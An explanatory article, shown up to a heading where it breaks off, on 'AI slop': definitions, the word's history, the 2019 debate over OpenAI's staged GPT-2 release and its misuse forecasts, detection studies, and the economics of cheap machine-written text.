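# AI slop: machine-written text on online platforms, and what the early warnings got right

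## What slop is and how machine-written text became cheap

AI slop is low-quality content that people make in quantity with generative AI and show to others who did not ask for it. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, and slop can be any of these. Written slop is often harder to spot than images because fluent prose lacks visible errors such as a sixth finger on a hand. Large amounts of it have appeared on websites, forums, social networks and search pages since late 2022. Some researchers had warned of this from 2019 on, while others thought the worry was exaggerated. There is now enough evidence to check who was right about what.

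Dictionaries define slop slightly differently. The definition in Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) refers to low quality, quantity and AI. The Australian dictionary Macquarie leaves out quantity and adds that the content often contains errors and is "not requested by the user", according to The New Daily's *Macquarie's word of the year is a load of slop* (2025). Cambridge's entry, quoted in Li and Banks's *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), does not require AI. It covers very low-quality internet content, "especially when it is created by artificial intelligence". Macquarie's condition that the user did not request the content is useful because it excludes cases such as a bad limerick that someone asked a chatbot to write.

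Scholars have also had trouble defining slop. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, gave up on a formal definition and listed what typical cases share: surface competence with little substance, far less effort than the same thing would take without AI, and a form suited to mass production. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, tried to measure slop and found that judgments depend a lot on the reader. They asked 19 people from writing, linguistics, philosophy and neighbouring fields what makes a text slop, turned the answers into a checklist, and had three professional copy-editors apply it to news articles and short answers to search queries. The editors mostly highlighted the same passages in the articles, but they agreed on whether a whole text was slop about as often as chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, a score that is 0 for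 chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one label is less common than the other, but a second statistic that allows for this was also low, from 0.07 to 0.21. Nobody can yet count slop directly, so researchers who want figures count machine-written text, some of which is not slop.

### The history of the word

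In the 1700s "slop" meant soft mud. By the 1800s it meant food waste that farmers gave to pigs, and then rubbish in general. A commenter on *Ask LLOG*, a June 2026 post on the linguists' blog Language Log, found an 1897 book review that uses the word for bad reading matter. Online it was slang on 4chan, an anonymous message board, where Li and Banks found it as early as February 2010. Users there used it for films and other entertainment they considered lazy and interchangeable. The journalist Max Read, in *What is "slop," exactly?*, puts more weight on an antisemitic 4chan coinage of 2016 for processed food, whose second half people later applied to other things.

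People began using the word for AI output in 2022, when companies released image generators such as DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, though for a while only insiders did. *Word: Slop* (O'Toole, 2024), a collection of dated early uses, includes the phrase "AI-generated slop" from Rolling Stone in January 2024. It also includes a post of 6 May 2024 by an account named deepfates, which predicted that "slop" would become the standard term for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email. Two days later Simon Willison, a British programmer and an enthusiast for the technology, published *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024). He argued that passing unreviewed machine output to other people is rude, and that the output is slop if it is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". Later that month Willison (2024) explained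 that a name is useful because, before people had the word "spam", it wasn't necessarily clear to everyone that sending junk mail was bad behaviour.

Google helped spread the word that same month when it put AI Overviews, which are machine-written answers, at the top of its US search results. One of them suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. In June, the linguist Adam Aleksic still thought the term had not yet reached a broad audience, according to *First came 'spam'. Now, with AI, we've got 'slop'* (2024), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Oxford shortlisted "slop" for its 2024 word of the year. Macquarie, Merriam-Webster and, as Axios noted in *"Slop" to the top* (2025), The Economist all chose it for 2025, and the American Dialect Society did the same in a vote on 9 January 2026. *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"* (Zimmer, 2026) notes that the society's nominee a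 year earlier had been "AI slop". By 2025, people understood that "slop" meant AI output without the "AI" in front.

### From GPT-2 to the writing tools of 2026

Written slop comes from language models, which are programs that developers train to predict the next word of a text. In training, the program estimates the next word in a passage of real writing, then adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, according to how far off the estimate was. It repeats this over millions of pages. To write, it starts from the user's opening, gives every possible next word a probability, adds one of the likelier ones to the text, and repeats. Predicting words well requires learning grammar, style and a fair number of facts, but no step in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true.

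In February 2019, the AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on eight million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it could continue an opening coherently for a page or more, though it often took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on technical ones. Some passages repeated themselves or changed subject abruptly, and some described fires burning under water. OpenAI expected the technology to lead to writing assistants, but also to spam and misleading news, and it initially withheld the full model.

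GPT-3 came out in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed American readers news articles of about 200 words and asked whether a person or a machine had written them. Readers were right 52% of the time for GPT-3's articles, where guessing would give 50%, and 86% of the time for articles from a deliberately bad model. The figure for GPT-3 was also 52% with articles of around 500 words. The hardest article to identify was a GPT-3 report on a split in the Methodist church, which only 12% of those who gave a verdict got right. The readers were members of the general public with no practice, so the result doesn't show how well experienced readers would do. GPT-3 also had no access to the events it was reporting and had to make up the details, which readers seldom noticed. Generating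 a hundred pages of such text used a few cents' worth of electricity, but at first people had to apply to OpenAI to use the model.

ChatGPT removed that obstacle in November 2022. OpenAI offered it as a free web page where anyone could type a request in ordinary language. GPT-2 had only continued the text it was given, but OpenAI trained the model behind ChatGPT further on people's ratings of its answers, so that it would do what a user asked. Read blames this further training for the blandness of machine prose. In Read's account, reviewers and companies both have reasons to prefer safe, instantly pleasing answers, so a model that learns from their scores gradually becomes bland. This is plausible, but Read offers no test of it.

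By 2026 people can get machine-written text without visiting a chatbot. Companies have built language models into search pages, word processors and social apps, and in November Willison was running one with 27 billion parameters on a laptop. Many people use these models to polish their own drafts, so it helps to distinguish AI-generated text, which a model wrote, from AI-edited text, which a person wrote and a model substantially revised. Sometimes traces of the model remain in the text. In June 2026 a member of New Brunswick's legislature giving a speech read out what was apparently a chatbot's note introducing "a more natural, flowing version" of the passage.

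Current models no longer produce absurdities such as burning seas, and the usual complaint now is that their writing is too similar. *SlopBench* (2026) ranks models by this sameness, measuring how often a model opens its answers in the same way and whether it writes more than a task calls for. It also compares the rhythm of a model's paragraphs and its use of stock constructions with human writing from before ChatGPT.

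### Machine-written, poor and false

Text can be machine-written, badly written or untrue, and any one of these can hold without the others. Brown and colleagues asked GPT-3 to correct the sentence "The patient was died" and got back "The patient died", which is machine-written and has nothing wrong with it. A freelancer who takes eight hundred words to explain, correctly, how to boil an egg has written poor text with no machine involved and no error in it. In 1835 the New York Sun ran a lively, well-made and popular series, written by a person, about animals that an astronomer had supposedly seen on the moon, none of which existed.

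Slop can be false, but it doesn't have to be. Willison's example is a Microsoft travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank among the sights a tourist should not miss. The food bank is real, so a fact-checker would have had little to correct. The page is slop because a machine produced it and apparently nobody who understood what tourists want read it before Microsoft published it. When Shaib and colleagues asked their 19 experts what makes a text slop, nine mentioned irrelevance and seven mentioned inaccuracy. False or misleading information is called misinformation, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

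Human writing can have the same faults. Shaib and colleagues illustrate their checklist with a news article written by a person, in which annotators marked many passages as sloppy. A program that estimates from the wording whether a model wrote a page therefore doesn't measure the page's quality, and a fact-check doesn't show who wrote it.

### Content farms, and how platforms reward volume

Mass-produced bad writing is much older than the web. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* goes back to Grub Street, the London district where, in the early 1700s, poor writers turned out pamphlets, satires and hack journalism for whoever would pay. Daniel Defoe and Jonathan Swift wrote for the same market, so such places can also produce good writing.

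The web's version was the content farm, an operation that publishes large amounts of cheap material to earn advertising money or search traffic. It didn't need AI. The operator looked up what people were searching for, paid freelancers to write something that matched each query, and placed advertisements around the result. A writer might get $3.50 for an article and need no knowledge of the subject. Around 2010, Demand Media, which owned the how-to site eHow, worked on a scale of a million items a month, the equivalent of four English-language Wikipedias a year, and Yahoo bought a competitor, Associated Content, for $90 million.

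Advertising income grows with the number of times visitors load a page, whether or not they find it useful. If advertisers pay five dollars per thousand views, an article bought from a freelancer for $3.50 breaks even after 700 views, and no single article has to be popular as long as there are enough of them. If a language model writes the article instead, the break-even point falls to a few views.

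Such sites get their visitors largely from search. A search engine keeps an index of the web and, for each query, ranks the matching pages by signals of relevance and quality, such as their wording and the links that other sites make to them. Readers rarely go far down the list, so publishers shape their pages to suit the signals, a practice called search engine optimization. Publishing many pages also helps, because each one is another chance to rank for something, and an obscure query may have no good page to compete with. In 2011, Google tried to push low-quality sites down its results with a change called Panda.

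Social network users don't search for the posts in their feeds. Software picks them by estimating which ones each person will like, share or comment on, and it treats every such reaction as a sign that the person wants more of the same. Li and Banks point out that this leaves users to avoid slop themselves, and that the "not interested" button often seems to do little. The ranking need not depend on whether a machine made the post; they cite a Facebook vice president, Jagjit Chawla, as saying that the company treats slop the same as content by humans. Several platforms also pay creators based on how their posts perform. In August 2026 TikTok's scheme was open to accounts with at least 100,000 views in the past 30 days. Creators who can't predict which posts will become popular, and who can make posts for almost nothing, do best by making many.

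Read concludes from this that slop is whatever producers have optimized so completely for easy making and easy consumption that it has lost all character, and that generative AI is better understood as a product of that culture than as its cause. The content farms support part of this argument, since the incentive to publish in bulk clearly came before the models. The argument accounts less well for quantity, because paying people for each article, even at $3.50, limits how many a farm can publish.

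On forums such as Reddit, each community has volunteer moderators who set the local rules and remove posts that break them, with some help from software. For most of the web's history this worked partly because writing a plausible post took longer than judging one. A model can now write one in seconds, but a moderator still needs a minute or two to judge it.

Unease about machine-written text is often called the "dead internet" theory. The original conspiracy theory, which a 2021 forum post made widely known, claimed that bots had already displaced most human activity online and that the US government was behind it, in order to manipulate the population. Most people who use the phrase today mean only that machines seem to be producing much of what they read. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used it this way in September 2025 when he remarked on how many Twitter accounts language models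 now appeared to run.

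## The 2019 debate over GPT-2: the warnings and the objections

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it warned that people might use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or faked social media posts, and automate spam and phishing. It didn't estimate how likely any of these uses was. It argued more generally that text models, like tools for faking images, audio and video, were making fake content cheaper to produce. It also described a small demonstration in which it trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews so that the model would write reviews for a chosen star rating and product category.

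OpenAI therefore published only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model, and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and that some other researchers could reproduce the results anyway. It hoped the field could discuss what to do while few groups had such a model, and promised to return to the question publicly in six months.

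OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, made bolder predictions to journalists. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), Clark said the technology would mature in "one or two years" and that people could then use it for disinformation or propaganda. Vincent (2019), in *OpenAI’s New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders*, quotes Clark as expecting that someone would eventually fill the internet with so much "coherent nonsense" that real people would struggle to have real conversations. This comes close to describing slop, because the volume does the damage even if nobody believes the text. Clark did not say when this would happen. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes an essay in which Clark conceded that it is easier to have the right idea about the future than to get the timing right.

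### The staged release and what OpenAI found

In May 2019 OpenAI moved to a staged release, publishing larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time and watching for misuse after each. It also gave four universities and institutes access to the larger versions under legal agreements. Cornell University, one of the four, measured how credible readers found the output.

| Size of GPT-2 (parameters) | OpenAI published it in | Credibility score (1 to 10) |
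|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | not in the survey |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | 6.91 |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full report on the release, includes the Cornell write-up. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had each model continue the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. They collected 300 stories per model and used a script to remove stray advertisements. For each model, 200 paid online respondents each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain summed the three ratings and rescaled the total, so a score of 6.91 means an average of a little under 3 out of 4 per question.

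The difference between the two largest models' scores was not statistically significant, and OpenAI cited the small gap as a reason for releasing the full model in November. The gap could justify only that last release. The significant jump was from 355 million to 774 million parameters, and OpenAI had already published the 774-million version in August, before Kreps and McCain wrote up this survey. The survey used a single news item, and all its stories came from GPT-2, so the scores don't show how a real article would have done. In an earlier survey with hand-picked continuations, readers judged the output of the two largest models credible about 75% of the time, roughly the same as for real New York Times articles.

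In their written comments, many respondents noticed errors but explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. Others were confused, and one complained of a story in which the United States and North Korea had fought two long nuclear wars. Several suspected "fake news", but no respondent suggested that the story lacked a human author.

OpenAI also built a detector, a program that estimates from wording alone whether a model wrote a text. It was right about 95% of the time on GPT-2's output. Solaiman and colleagues tested their detectors on equal numbers of machine-written and ordinary web passages, each about 350 words long. Accuracy was lower on shorter texts, passing 90% only at around 70 words, which is longer than many comments. It also depended on how GPT-2 chose among the likely next words. Some detectors trained on text produced with one setting did no better than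 chance on text produced with another. OpenAI concluded that 95% was too low to rely on the detector alone, and expected detection to get harder as models grew.

OpenAI's finding of "no strong evidence of misuse so far" did the most to calm people. Its staff had watched public forums, including ones where people had previously organized disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, mostly soon after the February headlines, but no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. By mid-May the discussion had died down.

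This is decent evidence about amateurs, since they plan in public, but it is weak evidence about governments or professional criminals, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge. For most of those nine months, the full model, which OpenAI had been worried about, also wasn't available for anyone to misuse.

The same report contains a forecast that got far less attention than the withheld model. It was still difficult to get convincing text out of GPT-2 without a person checking the output, and Solaiman and colleagues thought this gave someone a reason to build a public interface for producing text at scale. They considered such an interface a substantial threat because it would let unskilled people do what previously took programming, but they couldn't say when it would arrive.

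Another partner, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, tested deliberate misuse. It trained copies of GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing, and the copies soon produced propaganda in the vocabulary of each ideology. An existing detector missed nearly all of this propaganda, but it also almost never flagged human writing. The group therefore argued, from a small sample, that an investigator would have grounds for suspicion if the detector flagged even one or two percent of the posts from a network of accounts.

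### Howard and Zelikman: a web too full to use

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning group fast.ai, had helped develop some of the methods behind models like GPT-2 and had no part in OpenAI's announcement. He told Vincent that the technology already existed to fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible, context-appropriate prose that "would drown out all other speech and be impossible to filter". Howard was describing what the technology allowed, and did not say that anyone would use it this way or by when.

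The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated what it would cost someone else to build the model. OpenAI had trained its previous model in one month on eight graphics processors, the chips developers use for training. GPT-2 had ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed it would need 80 processors for a month. A rented server with eight processors cost $7.34 an hour, or around $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost roughly $50,000. Howard doubled this to about $100,000 to allow for trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for perhaps $20,000.

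Howard thought the likeliest misuse was a government trying to influence a foreign election, and such a government could easily spend $100,000. In Howard's view, the price would mostly stop small organisations, including those that might build defences. Withholding the model did give people a couple of months to prepare, which Howard valued for the same reason that security researchers warn a software maker before they publish a flaw. But Howard saw no practical defence except to use the same tools to identify disinformation and push back against it, and expected a broad community to do that better than a few laboratories. Howard was sure that people would use the technology maliciously, but ended up undecided about whether OpenAI should release it.

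Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, supported OpenAI's decision in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient. His main concern was astroturfing, which means faking widespread public support. Lobbyists had already done this when the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Their fake comments were detectable because nearly all followed the same template. Paying people to write varied comments is slow and expensive, but a language model could write any number of short, different comments in support of any position, in reply to any article.

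If someone published a complete model of this kind, Zelikman wrote, Reddit would be "basically flooded" with realistic but fake posts that pushed a position. Zelikman then went through the ways a site might respond:

- It could verify who its users are. This would end anonymity, and Zelikman thought a compromise likely, in which the site knows that an account belongs to a real person but other users don't know which one. People could still sell such accounts.
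- Users could listen only to people they trust. That produces echo chambers, and it doesn't suit a forum, where most participants are strangers.
- Everyone could write longer and more complicated posts, which GPT-2 handled badly. Few people want to write an essay every time they comment, and a better model would soon catch up.

Zelikman thought someone would probably put a copy of the model online within a few months, and that large companies and governments could build their own. The reason to withhold it anyway, in Zelikman's view, was to give lawmakers some time and get researchers used to making such decisions while the stakes were low.

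Solaiman and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that a flood of machine-written text would be impossible to filter. They agreed with Howard that software that reads posts would eventually fail, because a good enough model writes just as people do. But large platforms already relied heavily on other signals, such as how fast an account writes, how many accounts share an internet address, and who is connected to whom. These signals catch spam that people write by hand, so they should also catch a machine that runs a thousand accounts. They help much less when a thousand real people each paste in something a model wrote. Hardly anyone on either side in 2019 discussed that case, because almost all of them were thinking of deliberate deception.

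### Photoshop, and whether anyone could use the samples

Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient who did research on language at Stanford, had argued for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, the essay Zelikman was answering. Zhang divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout, so governments have to restrict access to the materials. But Zhang argued that a deceptive technology, which works on people's beliefs, loses most of its power once the public knows what it can do, so the best protection is to make it as widely known as possible.

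Zhang argued from the history of photography. Stalin could have his executed rivals erased from official photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let schoolchildren alter them, but after thirty years the resulting fakes had mostly been pranks and the occasional publicity stunt. Zhang expected text generators to follow the same course as society became more sceptical.

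Zelikman replied that photographs were never the main way people inform one another. They mostly illustrate something that someone has said or written. Readers who stop trusting pictures can therefore fall back on words, but they would have much less to fall back on if they stopped trusting words. Neither essay quite spells out a further problem with relying on scepticism. Zhang's argument is about belief, and scepticism does protect people from believing false posts. But Howard warned that other speech would get lost among machine-written posts, and a sceptical reader still has to find the genuine ones, which is harder for readers who have come to distrust everything.

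OpenAI agreed with Zhang more than the dispute over GPT-2's release suggests. In February it wrote that the public would need to become more sceptical of text online, and in November Solaiman and colleagues hoped the delay had given people time to get used to trusting what they read a little less. The two sides disagreed about whether people would learn this faster if they had access to the model.

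Zhang also argued that GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be dangerous. OpenAI had picked both the topic and the text of its best-known sample, a story about English-speaking unicorns. The topic helped because nonsense fits a nonsensical opening. Even so, the animals had one horn in one sentence and four in the next. Zhang wrote that none of the samples could be "directly misused by a malicious agent". Zhang later corrected the essay, which had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. The right ones were much closer in quality to the chosen stories.

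The errors would matter in a long article with careful readers, but less in fake news or short comments. Zelikman pointed out that fake news had never needed to be consistent, because it only has to roughly repeat the headline's claim. A two-line comment also gives a model little room to contradict itself. Respondents in the Cornell survey forgave errors they noticed, which supports Zelikman's point, but they were paid to read one story and had no reason to look anything up.

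### Old technology and a press campaign

Many researchers thought there was nothing to debate because GPT-2 was nothing new. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a blog post reproduced by Zeus News that the model was a good but ordinary step, the kind dozens of strong laboratories might take within a month or two. If so, OpenAI achieved nothing by withholding it. Lipton did think realistic machine-written text posed some risk to society, and had thought so since 2015, after he trained a network to fabricate product reviews in the style of particular reviewers.

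Zelikman accepted that the method was old and that the improvement came mostly from more data and computing power, but argued that the improvement was large where it mattered. Researchers measure language models by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, a test in which guessing the missing word requires understanding the whole passage, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6, compared with 99 for the best earlier model and 1 or 2 for people. On a collection of Wikipedia articles the gain was slight, from 18.3 to 17.48. These results gave some support both to critics who called GPT-2 a modest advance and to admirers who called it a large one, but faking an article requires the ability LAMBADA tests, which is keeping track of a long passage.

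A harsher objection was that OpenAI had hyped the model. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* reports that OpenAI briefed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they hold their stories until a set time. The stories then appeared together, and the Guardian told readers in one headline to brace for the robot apocalypse. The researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had been able to see the large model's results but no researcher Gardner knew had. Anima Anandkumar, another prominent researcher, accused OpenAI of using danger as clickbait. Yann LeCun joked that every new human might also generate fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. OpenAI's staff later explained that text generators in general worried them more than GPT-2 in particular, which the headlines had not conveyed.

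The briefing is documented and the motive is harder to establish, but neither affects whether the forecasts were sound. People outside machine learning were less critical. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University found that AI policy specialists reacted mostly positively, even though they didn't think this particular model was especially risky.

### Copies, and the cost of secrecy to defenders

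In August 2019, *OpenGPT-2* supported the claim that others would reproduce GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues released a model of the same size, with similar perplexity on most tests. Gokaslan and Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, adapted the code of Grover, a news-writing model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington. They used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, the amount Howard had estimated before doubling it to allow for mistakes.

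Another attempt shows that money alone didn't guarantee success. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a model of GPT-2's size for about a week on hardware at least as powerful as OpenAI's and announced that he would release it, in defiance of OpenAI's policy. OpenAI then helped him test it. *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019) reports perplexities, where lower is better, of about 44, 109 and 202 on three standard tests, compared with about 19, 9 and 37 for GPT-2. Leahy thought the model wrote worse than the smallest GPT-2, and after talking to OpenAI and others he decided to keep it private. The two attempts suggest that withholding GPT-2 gained around six months.

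Critics also argued that the delay did harm because defenders needed the model. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen said that secrecy slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, since models like GPT-2 were the best tools for recognizing their own text. Grover's developers had found that their model was the best detector of its own text. But Solaiman and colleagues' best detector for GPT-2 used RoBERTa, a model that doesn't generate text, and it consistently beat a detector of the same size based on GPT-2. OpenAI had also published hundreds of thousands of GPT-2 samples, so anyone could train a detector without the model.

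Cohen's objection is stronger where someone has trained the model further for a specific purpose. When OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews, a simple detector's accuracy fell to 76%. An outside researcher without the model could not make such samples to study.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have released everything, and welcomed a debate about the risks. It objected that OpenAI had published bullet points instead of a risk assessment, and had then denied independent researchers the means to make one. It also rejected the comparison with computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the company that makes it, waits for a repair, and then publishes. No company could repair society's vulnerability to fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing. EFF thought that waiting would make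 matters worse, because powerful institutions would reproduce the work while the public still didn't understand it. It asked OpenAI to at least give academics the full model, which OpenAI later did for a few through its partnerships.

The objections that students could copy GPT-2 for $50,000 and that secrecy hurt defenders are largely compatible, though they seem to conflict. By Howard's arithmetic, the price was trivial for a state but out of reach for most academics and small charities, so making everyone build their own copy kept out more defenders than determined attackers. The policy did keep out casual spammers, at least for a while, and they matter more to the history of slop than foreign governments do.

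Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, doubted that attackers would gain much from GPT-2. "You don't need AI to create fake news," he told MIT Technology Review, because people could easily do it themselves. Other researchers later expanded this point into an argument that fears of AI misinformation are overblown.

### Eight claims from 2019

Many of the statements from 2019 concern what people could do with language models, and fewer say what they would do. These are specific enough to check against later evidence:

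1. Within one or two years, language models would be good enough for people to use them for disinformation or propaganda (Jack Clark of OpenAI, to MIT Technology Review).
2. Plausible machine-written prose could fill Twitter, email and the web, drown out other speech and defeat any filter (Jeremy Howard, to Vincent).
3. Once a complete model was public, fake but realistic posts would flood Reddit and create the appearance of agreement where none existed (Zelikman).
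4. Sites would come under pressure to verify that their users are real people, probably through accounts that are verified but still anonymous (Zelikman).
5. Detecting machine-written text from its wording would get harder as models grew, and platforms would have to rely more on how accounts behave (Solaiman and colleagues).
6. As people learned what text generators can do, society would become more sceptical and the technology would lose most of its power to deceive (Zhang).
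7. People can easily make fake news without AI, so AI is less of a worry as a source of deception than the headlines suggested (Richard Socher, to MIT Technology Review).
8. Language models themselves are the best tools for recognizing the text they write, so withholding them does more to slow defenders than to slow copying (Vanya Cohen, to MIT Technology Review).

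## Why more text might or might not matter: the theoretical arguments

Richard Socher's point that people can make fake news without AI is compatible with Jeremy Howard's warning that machine-written prose could drown out everything else. Both accept that language models make text easier to produce. The effect depends on whether anyone reads the extra text and, if they do, on what it displaces.

### The price of a page

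If advertising brings in, say, $5 per thousand views, a $20 article needs 4,000 views to cover its cost, while a machine-written article that costs one cent needs two.

One cent per article is too high an estimate for the small models of 2026 and too low for the best ones. OpenAI charges by the token, a unit of text slightly shorter than the average word, and an article of about 1,100 words takes roughly 1,500 tokens. The table uses the rates in OpenAI's *Pricing* as of September 2026.

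| Model | Price per million tokens written | Cost of one article | Views needed at $5 per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | $0.40 | $0.0006 | 1 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | $1.20 | $0.0018 | 1 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | $20 | $0.03 | 6 |
| gpt-6-astra | $50 | $0.075 | 15 |

Discarded drafts and any reasoning a model does before it answers add to the cost. But even if they raised the cost of the most expensive article tenfold, it would need only 150 views to break even.

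The example assumes that an article's views don't depend on how many other articles there are. Suppose instead that readers give a topic a million views a month, worth $5,000 in advertising. That pays for 250 articles at $20 each, or 500,000 at one cent each. If publishers keep adding articles as long as each new one covers its cost, the lower cost leads to 2,000 times as many articles, with about two views each, and no increase in total views.

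The effect on the $20 article depends on how search engines and feeds distribute the million views. If they spread the views evenly, the $20 article also gets two views, and nobody can afford to write it. If they keep sending most readers to the better articles, hardly anyone sees the other half million pages. We can't tell which is happening by counting published pages.

Publishers also have costs that AI doesn't reduce, such as getting pages into a search engine's index and replacing accounts that a platform has banned. If the price of writing was holding publishers back, they should now be putting out huge numbers of pages with very few views each. If they instead give up as soon as a search engine or advertising network drops them, access to readers limited them more than the price of writing did.

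A platform might try to protect human work by paying only for good content. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) analyses a scheme in which the platform pays a fixed amount for content above a threshold of value, and every creator can use the same AI model. Once no creator can gain by changing strategy, nobody strictly prefers working by hand. Unless the AI model reproduces the original mix of content exactly, no choice of threshold and payment can restore that mix. The proof covers only payments of this form, and a different mix isn't necessarily worse.

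### Demand, attention and reach

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) makes the strongest case for calm, arguing that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, so extra supply changes little. False stories are already plentiful and free, while good journalism is often behind a paywall, yet the average internet user reads very few false stories. A small, very active group does most of the reading. Its members don't have special access to misinformation, but they tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online everywhere, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries. If few people want misinformation they can't already find, producing more of it won't add many readers.

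A false story also has no effect until somebody sees it, and AI doesn't give people more time to read. Simon and colleagues make similar arguments against fears that AI will make misinformation more convincing or tailor it to individuals. Propagandists could already make their material look professional if they wanted to. Better text generators don't improve the systems that deliver messages to chosen people, and reaching people still costs more than writing the messages. Personalized political advertising has had small effects at best.

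Language models can also help journalists, so reliable news may become more appealing too. Simon and colleagues estimate that the increase in misinformation's appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times larger than the increase for reliable content to tip the balance toward misinformation. They cite *Research note* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022), which simulates how people accept or reject news. The figure appears to follow from how rare misinformation is. The studies collected in *Research note* mostly put it at 1% to 5% of the news people consume in the United States and Europe.

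Suppose people see 1,000 news items, of which 50 are misinformation and 950 are reliable. If they become one percentage point more likely to accept reliable items, they accept 9.5 more of them. They would have to become 19 points more likely to accept misinformation to accept 9.5 more false items. If only 10 of the 1,000 items were misinformation, matching a one-point increase for reliable items would take a 99-point increase.

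This arithmetic assumes a fixed share of misinformation, but the worry about cheap text is that the share will rise. If it reached 10%, the ratio would fall to 9, and at 50% it would be 1. Acerbi and colleagues let the share grow in one version of their simulation by making items more common when people accepted them, as sharing and recommendations might. Misinformation took over only when this feedback was about a hundred times as strong for false items as for reliable ones. But they didn't simulate growth from cheaper production, which can happen even if no one believes the misinformation.

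The 1% to 5% figure also depends on how researchers counted. Nearly all the studies classified whole websites as reliable or unreliable, so a false article on a respectable site counted as reliable news. They also left out people's own posts and group chats, which is where large numbers of machine-written comments would appear.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies. They discuss misinformation that people spread on purpose. They set aside falsehoods that chatbots produce by accident, because they see no clear way for honest users' mistakes to spread. They don't discuss text that is merely low in quality. Their argument could therefore be right about propaganda, for which the 2024 elections were an early test, without settling much about slop.

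The argument from demand is weaker for slop than for conspiracy theories, which people seek out. Nobody looks for slop, but a page that resembles an answer can attract people looking for recipes or travel advice. Reaching an audience is also cheaper than it was for a propagandist who had to buy advertising, because feeds can recommend a producer's posts for free. Li and Banks report that TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram fund slop through their payments to creators while developing their own AI creation tools. Because attention is finite, each view of slop displaces a view of something else.

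Novels allow a test of this because researchers can observe sales as well as publication. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, none of which disclosed whether AI had written any of the text. Books with more than a quarter of their text flagged as machine-written made up 20% of the titles and 12.1% of sales around launch. But their share of all quarterly sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026, so weak demand did not keep them out of the market.

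Human authors seem to have lost income over the same period. Among books with no detected AI text, revenue per book around launch was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI arrived latest and revenue rose 35%. Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while quarterly revenue grew 9-fold. This comparison is less useful because their sample starts with books from January 2023, so by 2026 it contains many older titles, which would normally sell less than new ones.

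This evidence is observational, and something other than AI may have lowered revenue in the genres AI entered first. It does show that text can take a noticeable share of a market without being very good or winning most readers. One romance author reportedly published more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, roughly 250 per title.

### Lemons

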